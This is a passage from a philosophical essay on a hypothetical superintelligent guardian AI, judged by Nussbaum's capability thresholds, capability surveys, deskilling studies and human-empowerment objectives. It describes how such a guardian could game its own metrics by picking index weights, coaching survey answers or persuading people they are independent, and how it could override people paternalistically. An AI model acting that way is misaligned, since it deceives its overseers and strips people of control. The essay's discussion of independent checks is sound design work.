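Ruth's guardian gives her more safety and better health than any threshold would require. Nussbaum would not let this surplus make up for what Ruth has lost elsewhere. In her view, a nation cannot meet people's need for one capability by giving them a large amount of another, or money. Constitutional rights already work this way. A woman whose government violates her religious freedom has a claim against it even if she is comfortable and secure in every other respect. Nussbaum also refuses to use some people as a means to the capabilities of others, so the guardian could not justify Ruth's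 loss by her neighbours' gains.

Sometimes it is impossible to bring everyone above every threshold. Poor parents in the Indian state of Gujarat may keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. Nussbaum calls this choice tragic, and more than a trade-off between schooling and income, because either option does someone a wrong that nobody would have to bear in a fully just society.

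Nussbaum thinks people can sometimes rank the options in a tragic case, and that the better option may still wrong someone. In Aeschylus's play *Seven Against Thebes*, Eteocles chooses to kill his brother when the alternative is the destruction of the whole city. Losing the city would clearly be worse, but the killing is still a horrible wrong. Sen, by contrast, has argued that people cannot rank the options in tragic cases.

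Calling a choice tragic gives people a reason to prevent the next one. Kerala, another Indian state, introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than made up for the children's lost wages, and it nearly eliminated illiteracy. An official who had only calculated the best number of children to keep out of school would have had little reason to think of the meal. India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools.

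A superintelligence should be better than any state government at finding such solutions, so a drafter can demand more of it. Whenever the guardian reports that two capabilities conflict, it should have to publish the alternatives it considered, and people should be able to propose others.

### Arneson's objection and Timmer's reply

The philosopher Richard Arneson doubts that anyone can set these minimum levels without being arbitrary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism, he raises the worry that lives go better or worse by degrees, and that no point on the scale matters as much as a threshold is supposed to.

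He shows what can go wrong if the line overrides everything else. Suppose many people lead hellish lives far below it, and the available resources could either improve those lives enormously without lifting anyone over the line, or move one other person from just below it to just above. A rule that maximises the number of people above the line would give everything to that one person. Lowering the line makes a different problem worse, because more people would then be above it and the rule would deny them vast improvements to stop one person from slipping slightly below.

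If a guardian's target is to maximize the number of people above the minimum level, it will first help those just below that level, because they are the easiest to raise, and the worst-off may never get help.

Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, replies that some thresholds are obvious. If justice requires that people be well nourished, the threshold is enough food for that. In other cases, people disagree about the exact level but agree about who is below it. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed a precise poverty line to see that the survivors lacked food, shelter and medical care.

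Timmer also denies that bringing someone up to the threshold must outweigh everything else. Suppose the threshold is 10, and two people have 9 and 8. It might be worth moving to 10 and 7, because one of them would then have enough, but not to 10 and 1. This deals with Arneson's hard cases, but if Nussbaum accepted it, her threshold would no longer be a guarantee, because other gains could outweigh it.

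Some levels will remain doubtful. Timmer mentions several ways to treat them, such as counting them as below the threshold or leaving them to officials' discretion. A guardian should not have that discretion, because it could judge Ruth free enough after a new restriction and also unsafe enough to need one. The drafter should resolve the doubt against the guardian in both cases, counting a doubtful level as a shortfall if the guardian caused it, but not if the guardian wants to use it as a reason to interfere.

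### Losses that spread

Setting a separate threshold for each item overlooks that one loss often leads to others. In *On Fertile Functionings*, de-Shalit and Wolff (2013) call a disadvantage "corrosive" when its effects are likely to spread to other parts of a person's life. Their examples are drug addiction, homelessness and possibly uncontrollable debt. A "fertile" functioning has the opposite effect, and they suggest that having supportive friends is one. They want governments to prioritize preventing corrosive disadvantages and building fertile functionings.

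Nussbaum applies both ideas to Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat whose husband abused her. The violence endangered her health, emotional life, relationships and ability to plan. A loan from a women's organisation then helped her stay away from him, earn a living and take part in politics.

Vasanti's case supports giving protection from assault a high priority. But people use their political power to recover other things they lose, so losing that power may be just as corrosive, though it acts more slowly. If a guardian took it away when little else was going wrong, people might not notice any further harm until the guardian made a bad decision that no one could reverse.

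Vasanti's story also shows why a capability has to be secure. Before the organisation lent her money, she depended on a loan from her brothers, who could demand repayment or turn her out of the house at any time. The new loan was safe as long as she worked regularly and made the payments. Nussbaum adds that a government does not make people secure by bewitching them into feeling secure.

### Counting shortfalls

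A drafter who has to compare whole policies may want a single number. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, describe a way to calculate one from shortfalls on separate items. It works as follows:

1. Choose the items and set a "deprivation cut-off" for each, which is the level that counts as enough.
2. Give each item a weight, so that the weights add up to one.
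3. For each person, add up the weights of the items on which she falls short. The total is her deprivation score.
4. Set a second cut-off, the score at which a person counts as deprived overall.
5. Calculate *H*, the share of the population who count as deprived, and *A*, their average score. With equal weights, *A* is the average share of items they lack.
6. Multiply them. The index, *H* × *A*, is 0 if nobody counts as deprived and 1 if everyone lacks everything.

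If someone already counted as deprived lost another capability, *H* would stay the same, but *A* and the index would rise. Alkire and Foster suggest reading the index as a measure of "unfreedom".

The method follows part of Nussbaum's rule by ignoring surpluses, so extra health cannot cancel a shortfall in anything else. But it adds up shortfalls across items and people, so a gain for one person can outweigh a loss for another.

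The second cut-off is hard to choose. Requiring only one shortfall will count most of the population as deprived if the list is long, while requiring a shortfall on every item overlooks someone who lacks everything except good health. In *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, Alkire, Foster and colleagues leave this decision to the user, along with the items, their cut-offs and their weights, and acknowledge that designing a measure involves value judgements.

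### An invented city of 1,000 people

The following example uses invented numbers. A city has 1,000 people, and the drafter compares policies on four equally weighted capabilities: bodily integrity, political control, affiliation and work. For now, bodily integrity covers only safety from assault. Anyone who falls short on at least one capability counts as deprived.

Without a guardian, 100 of the 1,000 people are assaulted each year. Under total surveillance nobody is, but all 1,000 fall below the minimum for political control because they can no longer organise in private. Under targeted restraint, the guardian detains people it expects to be violent. Each year 20 people are still assaulted, and the guardian wrongly detains 30 others for so long that they lose their jobs and their family lives.

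| Policy | Who falls short | *H* | *A* | *H* × *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 100 people on bodily integrity | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Total surveillance | 1,000 people on political control | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Targeted restraint | 20 people on bodily integrity, and 30 others on both affiliation and work | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

With these settings, the index is the number of shortfalls divided by the 4,000 possible. There are 100 shortfalls without a guardian, 1,000 under total surveillance and 80 under targeted restraint, so targeted restraint scores best.

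This policy violates Nussbaum's rule against trade-offs. Nothing the 30 people gained makes up for losing their jobs and family lives, and neither does the safety of 80 other people. But the other two policies also violate the rule, since each leaves somebody below a threshold, and a state that fails to protect people from assault wrongs them too. The rule therefore shows that the choice is tragic, but not which policy to choose. A drafter could strengthen the rule by forbidding the guardian to push anyone below a threshold itself, but then only the policy with 100 assaults would pass.

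The index does pick a policy, but its choice depends on the weights. Let *w* be the weight on bodily integrity, and let the other three items share the rest equally. The three scores are then:

- No guardian: 0.1*w*
- Total surveillance: (1 − *w*)/3
- Targeted restraint: 0.02*w* + 0.03 × 2(1 − *w*)/3 = 0.02

With these numbers, targeted restraint scores 0.02 whatever the weight. Having no guardian scores 0.025 when all four weights are equal, but less than 0.02 once *w* drops below 0.2, so these two policies swap ranks. If *w* rises above 0.94, total surveillance has the best score of the three. A guardian that chose the weights could therefore justify any of the policies without falsifying any facts.

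Changing the definition of an item can have the same effect. If the drafter follows Nussbaum and counts free movement as part of bodily integrity, each of the 30 detained people falls short on three items, and the index for targeted restraint rises to 0.0275. Having no guardian then scores better than targeted restraint, even with equal weights.

Raising the second cut-off from one item to two makes the index fall to zero under total surveillance, because everyone lacks only one item and so nobody counts as deprived. The index also falls to zero without a guardian. Targeted restraint scores 0.015, so it becomes the worst of the three.

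The total also doesn't show who bears the losses. Suppose all 30 wrongly detained people belong to a minority of 100. That group's index, with the original settings, is at least 0.15, more than seven times the city's. The method can show this if someone calculates the index for each group, because the city's index is the average of its groups' indices, weighted by group size.

### Decisions to make in advance

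The drafter must fix the items, cut-offs and weights before the guardian starts work, and preferably before anyone knows which policy those choices would favour. Changing them later should require the same majority as amending the list, since lowering an item's weight can remove a protection as effectively as deleting the item. The guardian should also have to report results for each group and under several sets of weights, so that people can see when its recommendation depends on one group or one set of weights.

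Some losses should be ruled out, whatever the benefits. The guardian should not be able to justify taking away everyone's political control on the grounds that this would prevent more assaults, because people need that control to correct the weights in the index. The index can then help compare the remaining policies.

The city also has to decide how many wrongful detentions it will accept for each assault prevented. Equal weights already imply an answer, because an assault takes one item from its victim and a wrongful detention takes two. A wrongful detention therefore counts as a net gain on the index whenever it prevents more than two assaults. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied loosely, his ratio would allow 8 wrongful detentions for the 80 assaults prevented, rather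 than 30.

A limit of zero wrongful detentions would rule out detaining people because they are predicted to be violent, since any way of predicting violence makes mistakes. Whatever limit the city chooses, it should give wrongly detained people a quick hearing and compensation. On Nussbaum's view, the guardian has wronged them even if the city was right to accept the risk.

It would be better still to find a solution like the midday meal for this city. The 30 people lose their jobs and family lives because the guardian detains them early and for a long time. If it waited and caught each attacker's arm at the last safe moment, as it did with Owen, its mistakes would usually delay people by a few minutes. If it still prevented 80 assaults, only the 20 victims would fall short, and the index would be 0.005. The cut-off for free movement would have to count all of a person's stops over a year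 together. Otherwise, the guardian could hold the same innocent man for five minutes every morning without breaching it.

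## Measuring what people are able to do

The table for the invented city listed how many people fell short on each capability. In a real city, somebody would have to find this out, and many of the facts they needed would be about things that never happened. Suppose Ruth makes no large investment in the year after the guardian blocks her transfer. Her bank statements would look the same whether she had lost interest, wanted to invest but expected another refusal, or no longer thought of investing as something she could do.

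Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, call capability unobservable for this reason. Existing statistics help little because many record only what people chose, as the Glasgow Centre for Population Health (2008) pointed out.

### Three imperfect methods

Researchers often infer capabilities from functionings. If many people in a district are malnourished, they probably cannot get enough food, since few people choose to go hungry. But this method counts a person who is fasting as deprived. It also counts people as capable when they are acting under compulsion. If a guardian forced Ruth to see a doctor every month, she would score perfectly on access to health care.

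Asking people for their reasons reduces the first error. *The Development of Capability Indicators* (Anand, Hunter and colleagues, 2009) describes a British survey that asked people whether they ate fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week. The researchers counted a "no" as a deprivation only if the person could not afford to, so vegetarians counted as adequately nourished. But the result depends on which reasons the researchers treat as obstacles. When they asked whether anything prevented people from moving home, only lack of money counted against the capability. If the guardian refused to let Ruth move, she would have to tick "some other reason", and the survey would record her as able to move.

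A second method is to ask people what they are able to do. Someone who is fasting can say that she could eat. But people do not always know their options. In Harris's example, officials cancel a passport in secret, so its holder would still say that she could travel abroad. Other people underestimate what they can do, perhaps because a neighbour has told them that the guardian forbids something it allows.

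Researchers can also record people's resources and the obstacles they face. An inspector with access to the passport office would find the cancellation. But inspectors find only the obstacles they look for, and conversion factors make it hard to infer what a person can do from what she owns. Ruth has clean title to her flat and no law forbids her to sell it, so an inspector who checked only those things would conclude that she could.

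The three methods fail in different ways, so a city should use all of them and investigate when they disagree. For example, if Ruth says she can sell her flat and the law allows it, but nobody in her position has sold one for five years, the city should find out why.

### The ICECAP-A questionnaire

The ICECAP-A is the best-known short questionnaire that asks people directly what they are able to do. Health economists in Britain developed it to judge treatments and social care by more than their effects on health. They interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives, then another 18 to settle the wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. The questionnaire covers five attributes: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment.

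For each attribute, people choose one of four statements. For autonomy, the options are "I am able to be completely independent" (level 4), being independent in many things (level 3), being independent in a few things (level 2), and being unable to be at all independent (level 1). A person's answers form a five-digit code, from 44444 for full capability to 11111 for none.

Turning a code into a score requires knowing how much people value each level. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible codes, too many to ask anyone about. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) used best–worst scaling instead. Interviewers showed each person 16 imaginary lives, each with one level of every attribute, and asked for the best and worst feature of each life. Half the sample saw a mirror-image set of lives. If people often pick full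 attachment as the best feature and no attachment as the worst, attachment must matter a good deal to them.

Flynn and colleagues used the choices of 413 people to estimate a value for each of the 20 levels, adjusting for differences in how consistently people chose. They then rescaled the values so that 11111 scores 0 and 44444 scores 1.

| Attribute | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
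| Stability: feeling settled and secure | 0.2221 | 0.1915 | 0.1013 | −0.0008 |
| Attachment: love, friendship and support | 0.2276 | 0.1890 | 0.0964 | −0.0239 |
| Autonomy: being independent | 0.1881 | 0.1560 | 0.0836 | 0.0063 |
| Achievement: achieving and progressing | 0.1811 | 0.1588 | 0.0909 | 0.0210 |
| Enjoyment: enjoyment and pleasure | 0.1811 | 0.1540 | 0.0693 | −0.0026 |

Moving up from the lowest level adds more than reaching the highest one, so the score favours helping people who have very little.

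Suppose that before the guardian arrived, Ruth felt secure in only a few areas of her life, had plenty of love and friendship, was completely independent, could achieve things in many aspects of her life, and had little enjoyment. Her code was 24432, and her score was 0.1013 + 0.2276 + 0.1881 + 0.1588 + 0.0693 = 0.7451. The guardian then makes her completely secure, takes away all her independence, and gives her a lot of enjoyment. Her code is now 44134, and her score is 0.2221 + 0.2276 + 0.0063 + 0.1588 + 0.1811 = 0.7959, so by this measure she is better off.

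In the questionnaire's score, a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another, which is incompatible with Nussbaum's thresholds. A city that used the questionnaire should therefore publish the five answers separately and set a minimum for each. The score's weights also come from British adults interviewed in 2010, who had no reason to imagine losing their independence to a machine.

Even the separate answer on autonomy could mislead. *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* explains that this attribute came from people's desire to be their own person and not a liability to others. A guardian could completely satisfy the desire not to be a liability. An old man whose robots do everything for him might call himself completely independent because he no longer has to trouble his daughter.

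Al-Janabi and colleagues tested whether the answers reflect freedom, using 418 interviews from the same survey. People who said they could often do the things they wanted in life had an average ICECAP-A score of 0.90, compared with 0.49 for the seven people who said they never could. Answers to this question correlated more strongly with the ICECAP-A score (0.54) than with a standard health questionnaire (0.44) or a question about happiness (0.30). For two other questions about freedom, the ICECAP-A's advantage was small and could have been due to chance. Because all of this evidence is self-reported, it can show that people's answers were consistent but not that they judged their options correctly.

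Researchers have already used the questionnaire to study a large protective restriction. *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing* asked adults in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands to rate their lives at the time of the survey and, from memory, during the first coronavirus restrictions in April 2020 and before them in February 2020. A city could ask residents about life before its guardian in the same way, but only while they still remembered it. It would be better to survey them before switching the guardian on.

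### Longer surveys

Covering Nussbaum's ten capabilities takes more than five questions. Anand and colleagues wrote more than 60 indicators based on her list because existing British household surveys covered too little of it. The polling company YouGov used the indicators to survey 1,048 adults in February 2005, and the survey took about 20 minutes to complete.

The researchers then found that seventeen indicators, from several parts of Nussbaum's list, correlated with overall life satisfaction. Three of them did so for men and women separately: having a plan for one's life, not feeling worthless, and feeling that one plays a useful part in things outside work. Each step up in feeling useful was associated with about a third of a point more satisfaction on a seven-point scale. This gives some support to adding "being needed by other people" to the list, though satisfied people may also be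 more inclined to feel useful.

Anand and colleagues describe the survey as proof that ordinary survey methods can measure capabilities. Anand, Roope and Peichl (2016) later concluded in *Wellbeing Evidence for the Assessment of Progress* that wider routine surveys could put Sen's theory fully into practice. That seems too optimistic for some items. The main question on play is whether people have recently been enjoying their recreation, which is a functioning rather than a capability. The question on political control does concern a capability, since people say whether they can take part in politics if they want to. Some questions on emotions came from mental health surveys, so their link with satisfaction is unsurprising. Contrary to what one would predict, people who expected racial discrimination at work were slightly more satisfied with their lives.

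Researchers have also used capability measures with people who live under real paternalistic powers. The OxCAP-MH is a 16-item questionnaire for people with mental illness that covers areas such as safety, friendship, housing, self-determination and influence over local decisions. Each item counts equally towards a score from 0 to 100. *Psychometric validation of a multi-dimensional capability instrument for outcome measurement* (Vergunst, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the questionnaire on 172 patients with psychosis. They were taking part in a trial of community treatment orders, which legally oblige people to keep to their treatment after they leave hospital.

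The questionnaire gave consistent results. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different items correlate, was 0.79, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.70. When 50 patients filled it in twice, a week apart, agreement between their two scores was 0.86 out of a possible 1. But only 57 of the 311 patients who were sent the questionnaires returned both, and they were more likely than the rest to have homes of their own.

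Scores can be consistent without being accurate. Patients' scores correlated fairly closely with how they rated their own health (0.52), but hardly at all with an index of employment, housing and social contact (0.12). Vergunst and colleagues had expected a weak link, because the index records facts about patients' situations and the questionnaire records how free they feel. Only two of the 172 patients had regular paid work, so employment could hardly explain differences between them. Still, a home and a job affect what people can do, so a city should not use a measure that barely reflects them as its only evidence.

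The OxCAP-MH is also better suited to measuring change in groups than in individuals. Vergunst and colleagues calculated that one person's score must change by about 9 points before the change is unlikely to be measurement error, or 18 by a stricter standard. A 6-point fall in Ruth's score could therefore be measurement error, but a 6-point fall in the average for 1,000 people would be very unlikely to be, because random errors in individual answers mostly cancel out.

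### When people say they are content

A large sample does not help if everyone errs in the same direction. Sen wrote that people such as beggars and landless labourers can come to terms with deprivation, and he cited a striking case. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, health researchers surveyed widows and widowers near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did. Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier, and thought they had learned not to treat their own health as something to complain about.

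Nussbaum describes similar cases in *Women and Human Development*. Vasanti stayed with her abusive husband for years, partly because she thought women had to put up with abuse. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less than the men earned, with no prospect of promotion, and did not protest because she thought this was how things were. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without clean water were not angry about their conditions until a government programme taught them that these were unusual. They then began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. A satisfaction survey would probably have recorded the programme as a failure.

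Critics reply that it is disrespectful to discount what people say about their own lives. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veil and live in partial seclusion. Many of them dislike some parts of the practice, value others and bargain for what they can get, though outsiders tend to see them as dupes. Elizabeth Barnes, another philosopher, similarly argues that when people explain away disabled people's reports of good lives as adaptation, they assume that disability is bad for those who have it, which is the point in dispute.

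Each side is right about some cases, and researchers can often tell which side is right by looking at people's circumstances. They can ask whether a woman knew of other ways to live, whether she could have taken one up, and what would have happened to her if she had tried. The women in Andhra Pradesh lacked information, and the programme gave it to them without telling them what to want.

A guardian could abuse either position, so the drafter should not let it use either one to gain power. The guardian should not be allowed to take away an item on the list because Ruth is content, or to overrule her on the suspicion that her preferences are adaptive. People who suspect adaptation can offer her information and a real alternative, then accept her answer.

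### What a guardian adds

A guardian would make all of these problems worse. If it stopped every risky attempt, it would remove the evidence of whether people could manage without it. After it blocks Ruth's transfer, nobody learns whether the restaurant would have closed, or how well she would have coped if it had. After ten years, few people in the city would have made a large decision on their own, and nobody could tell from their records whether they still knew how.

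The guardian could also shape people's wants, which would distort their answers to questions about capability as well as satisfaction. One of Anand's indicators for practical reason is agreement with the statement "My idea of a good life is based on my own judgement". If the guardian had shaped Ruth's judgement without her noticing, she would agree strongly.

The third problem arises if the guardian's success depends on the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In England in the 2000s, hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some left patients waiting outside in ambulances so that the four hours would not start. A guardian with a target for ICECAP-A scores would have much subtler methods. Instead of giving people real independence, it could persuade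 them that they already had it, which would probably be easier.

### Feeling capable and being capable with AI

People who use today's AI systems already provide some evidence that how able people feel can differ from how able they are. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Between April and July 2025, the researchers, several of them from Google, collected video diaries and interviewed people at home and at work. Most participants felt that AI had made them more able to shape their lives, and they mentioned work, clearer thinking, managing their emotions and dealing with other people. Those with the least stable lives tended to report the largest gains.

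Failures did little to change this. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways, including leaving a religious cult. One man noticed he was about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Few participants felt more able to influence government, the labour market or AI itself. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may not last. The sample was small and chosen for heavy use, and the researchers did not test what participants could do without AI.

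Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that would give them the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had never had it solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

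That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an assistant could do well on those and stay in. In a second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 per cent for people who had the assistant against 77 per cent for those who didn't, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear. People who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this last comparison does not prove that asking for answers made people do worse.

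Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could accept a small penalty for a correct hint from a simulated AI. In the final test, those who had been offered hints at a small penalty were as accurate as those offered none, but took about 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. People who had asked for hints later did worse alone than their performance with help had suggested. Those who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help tended to improve more. After adjusting for this share and for initial ability, the researchers found no clear link between the number of hints and improvement.

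Most of these sessions lasted less than an hour, but there is some evidence from the workplace. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at several hospitals. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the hospitals introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. *Epistemic Transfer* also cites work in which researchers found no loss of skill, and a school experiment in which an AI tutor designed to guide pupils avoided most of the harm done by unrestricted AI.

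The loss of skill therefore seems to depend on the kind of help, and a guardian could choose the better kind. But a city that judged people's skill by how capable they felt, or by how well they performed with help, might not notice if the guardian chose the worse kind.

### Checks for a guarded population

The most direct check is to test people's unaided skills. The city should begin testing before the guardian starts work, because afterwards there may be nobody unaffected by it to compare people with. People don't need to keep every skill, so the tests should concentrate on those they need to run their lives and question the guardian, such as reading a contract, judging a business plan or chairing a meeting. A good result would show that Ruth could judge an investment, but not that the guardian would let her make one.

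Trial withdrawals test both. The city could choose people by lot, ask them to agree to lose the guardian's help at an unannounced time during the year, and watch how they manage their money, travel or health appointments. Liu and colleagues' experiments, which tested people on three fractions problems, offer a model, but a real withdrawal should last longer. People who struggle on the first day but manage well after a month were out of practice, while those still struggling may have lost the ability. The guardian should keep stopping assaults during the trial, and the trial should exclude decisions where a mistake could kill someone. Some people will refuse to take part, probably including many of the most dependent, so the city should publish how many refuse.

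Records of refused requests are easier to collect but also easier to misread. Suppose that in its first year the guardian receives 1,000 requests to make risky investments and refuses 400. Ten years later it receives 50 and refuses 5. The refusal rate has fallen from 40 per cent to 10, but this may be because people have stopped asking, not because the guardian has become more permissive. Unemployment figures have the same weakness, because they usually leave out people who have given up looking for work. The city should therefore publish the number of requests as well as the refusal rate, and ask a sample of people what they wanted to do but never requested.

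A record of refusals also cannot show whether the refusals were justified. To find out, the guardian would have to let some of the refused requests through. Suppose the city has allowed it to refuse a certain kind of investment, and it refuses 10,000 a year. An independent office picks 200 of these at random and lets the investors go ahead if they still want to. If 60 of the 200 turn out well, about 30 per cent of all the refusals were probably mistaken, give or take 6 percentage points. For the same reason, lenders sometimes approve a few loans they would normally reject. The method suits risks that people take with their own money, but the city could not use it on people like Owen, because a wrong guess would harm someone else.

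A body that the guardian does not run must carry out all of these checks. It should have its own staff, interviewers and records, and choose its samples by a method the guardian cannot influence. It should also change some of the questions each year without notice, so that the guardian cannot coach people in the answers. A superintelligence that knows everyone in the city might soon learn the new questions anyway. It would help more to ensure that the guardian gains nothing from a high score, so a good result should never earn it wider powers. The results should go to the council and the public, who can treat a bad one as a reason to investigate.

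The body should also decide in advance what it will do when its measures disagree. Satisfaction might rise for five years while unaided skill falls and people make fewer requests. The guardian would have a plausible explanation, that people are happy and no longer need to do these things themselves. Before accepting it, the city should withdraw the guardian's help from a random sample of people for long enough to find out whether they can still do these things.

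## Building human power into an AI's goals and tests

A city can use surveys, skills tests and trial withdrawals to learn what its guardian has already done to people. It would be safer if the guardian's own goals gave it a reason to leave people able to act. Engineers could try to write the city's list into those goals, but a machine can interpret almost every item, from practical reason to property, in more than one way. Some AI researchers therefore want an AI to protect people's power to reach whatever goals they have, without using a list, so that nobody has to decide which goals are good.

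### Control as information

The original formula of this kind comes from three computer scientists, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv. In 2005 they defined "empowerment" as the largest amount of information that someone's actions can carry into their future surroundings. Imagine Ruth in a room with four buttons. If each button opens a different door, anyone who sees which door is open can tell which button she pressed, so her action has carried two bits of information. If all four buttons open the same door, the open door reveals nothing about what she did, and her empowerment is zero. The formula is:

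*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S′*), where *I*(*A*; *S′*) = *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′*|*A*)

Here *A* is her action, *S′* is the state of the world that follows, and *H* is uncertainty measured in bits. *H*(*S′*) is how uncertain the outcome is when we don't know her action, and *H*(*S′*|*A*) is how uncertain it is when we do. The difference measures how much her action determines the outcome. With four working buttons, it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the buttons open doors at random, it is 2 − 2 = 0 bits, because the outcome varies but she doesn't control it. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the ways she could choose among the buttons, so it depends on what she could do and not on what she usually does. In that respect, it resembles a capability more than a functioning.

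Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham think this formula leaves out too much. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they point out that it is hard to compute and does not mention goals. It also ignores human error, so an AI that maximised it would offer people as many options as possible, far more than they could cope with.

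### Counting the goals within reach

Their own metric starts from goals. A goal is a set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which Ruth owns part of a restaurant. The AI does not guess which goal she has. For every goal she might have, it estimates the probability *V* that she would reach it if she tried, given what she knows, how often she makes mistakes and how other people behave. Her power *W* is then:

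*W* = log₂ *X*, where *X* is the sum of *V*^ζ over all her possible goals

If a person can reach *k* goals with certainty, *W* is log₂ *k*. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has *X* = 1 + 1 = 2 and one bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has *X* = 4 × (½)² = 1 and zero bits of power.

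This approach is attractive to an engineer because the AI mainly needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each state. Heitzig and Potham contrast this with London and Heidari's approach, which requires a list of fundamental capabilities that is difficult to compile and an AI that understands what the items mean. Their own AI still needs some understanding of meaning, because it must model human habits and social norms. It also assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This assumption is unrealistic, but it gives the AI a reason to make binding promises, because people can plan around promises they can rely on.

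To combine people, the AI gives each person a score of −1/*X* (in the version the two recommend) and adds up the scores. Someone with two certain goals contributes −½, and someone with eight contributes −⅛, so an extra option raises the total most when it goes to someone who has few. The formula also protects a person's last choice. If the AI reduces Ruth from two goals to one, her score falls from −½ to −1. Raising one neighbour from two goals to any number adds less than ½, so that trade always lowers the total.

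The trade can produce a net gain when more neighbours benefit. Raising two of them from two goals to five adds 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total, which is more than Ruth lost. An AI with these settings would therefore take away her last choice to give two other people three more options each, which Nussbaum's thresholds forbid.

The AI also adds up its scores over time, giving later moments less weight. A further exponent makes it prefer steady overall human power to power that rises and falls. For example, it would rather have one person hold one bit of power while another holds two, and then have them swap, than have both hold one bit now and two bits later.

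Finally, the AI maximises only "softly". It usually picks the action with the best score but sometimes picks another, with a probability that falls as the score gets worse. Trying other actions can help it learn about the world, but the more important reason for softness is that the metric probably misses subtle aspects of power. An AI that pushed the score as high as possible might ruin whatever the metric missed. Softness reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because an AI with a mistaken metric will still favour the wrong actions most of the time.

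Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a gridworld, a small simulated floor of squares. A human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that the human could not open. The robot had no information about this goal and treated every open square as a place the human might want to go. It learned by trial and error which actions increased the human's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way.

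A guardian most needs to learn to get out of the way, and the robot did this without being programmed to. But the test had only one human and one door, with nothing dangerous behind it, so the robot never had to choose between protecting someone and leaving them free.

### Axioms and unwelcome incentives

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham published a more careful derivation in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The paper states conditions that a measure of power should meet and proves which formulas satisfy them. One condition, neutrality, requires that a person's power depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. Another requires that power add up across independent choices. Together with a few more, these conditions imply that the measure must use the logarithm and exponent of the earlier metric, leaving only the exponent's size open. Further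 conditions limit trade-offs between people and ensure that adding a new citizen with unlimited power would not improve the total.

In the paper, a parameter ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality and so determines how many other people's gains a person's last choice is protected against. If *k* other people start at one bit, no gain to them can make up for one person's fall from one bit to zero, as long as *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. At the earlier setting of ξ = 1, the limit is one person. To protect Ruth against the combined gains of 999 neighbours, a drafter would have to set ξ at about 10. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

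Several of the incentives they derive would suit a guardian well. The AI would limit how many options it offers, because people choose badly from very long lists. The ideal number is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably someone picks the option that serves her goal. With ζ = 2, that gives about 6 options at β = 2 and 19 at β = 3. The AI would also ask people to confirm irreversible orders. In their example, someone gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and loses 1 per cent of a goal's value with each step of delay. By their formula, she scores 0.89 out of 1 if the AI obeys at once. Asking for one confirmation raises the score to 0.96, and asking for two lowers it to slightly below 0.96.

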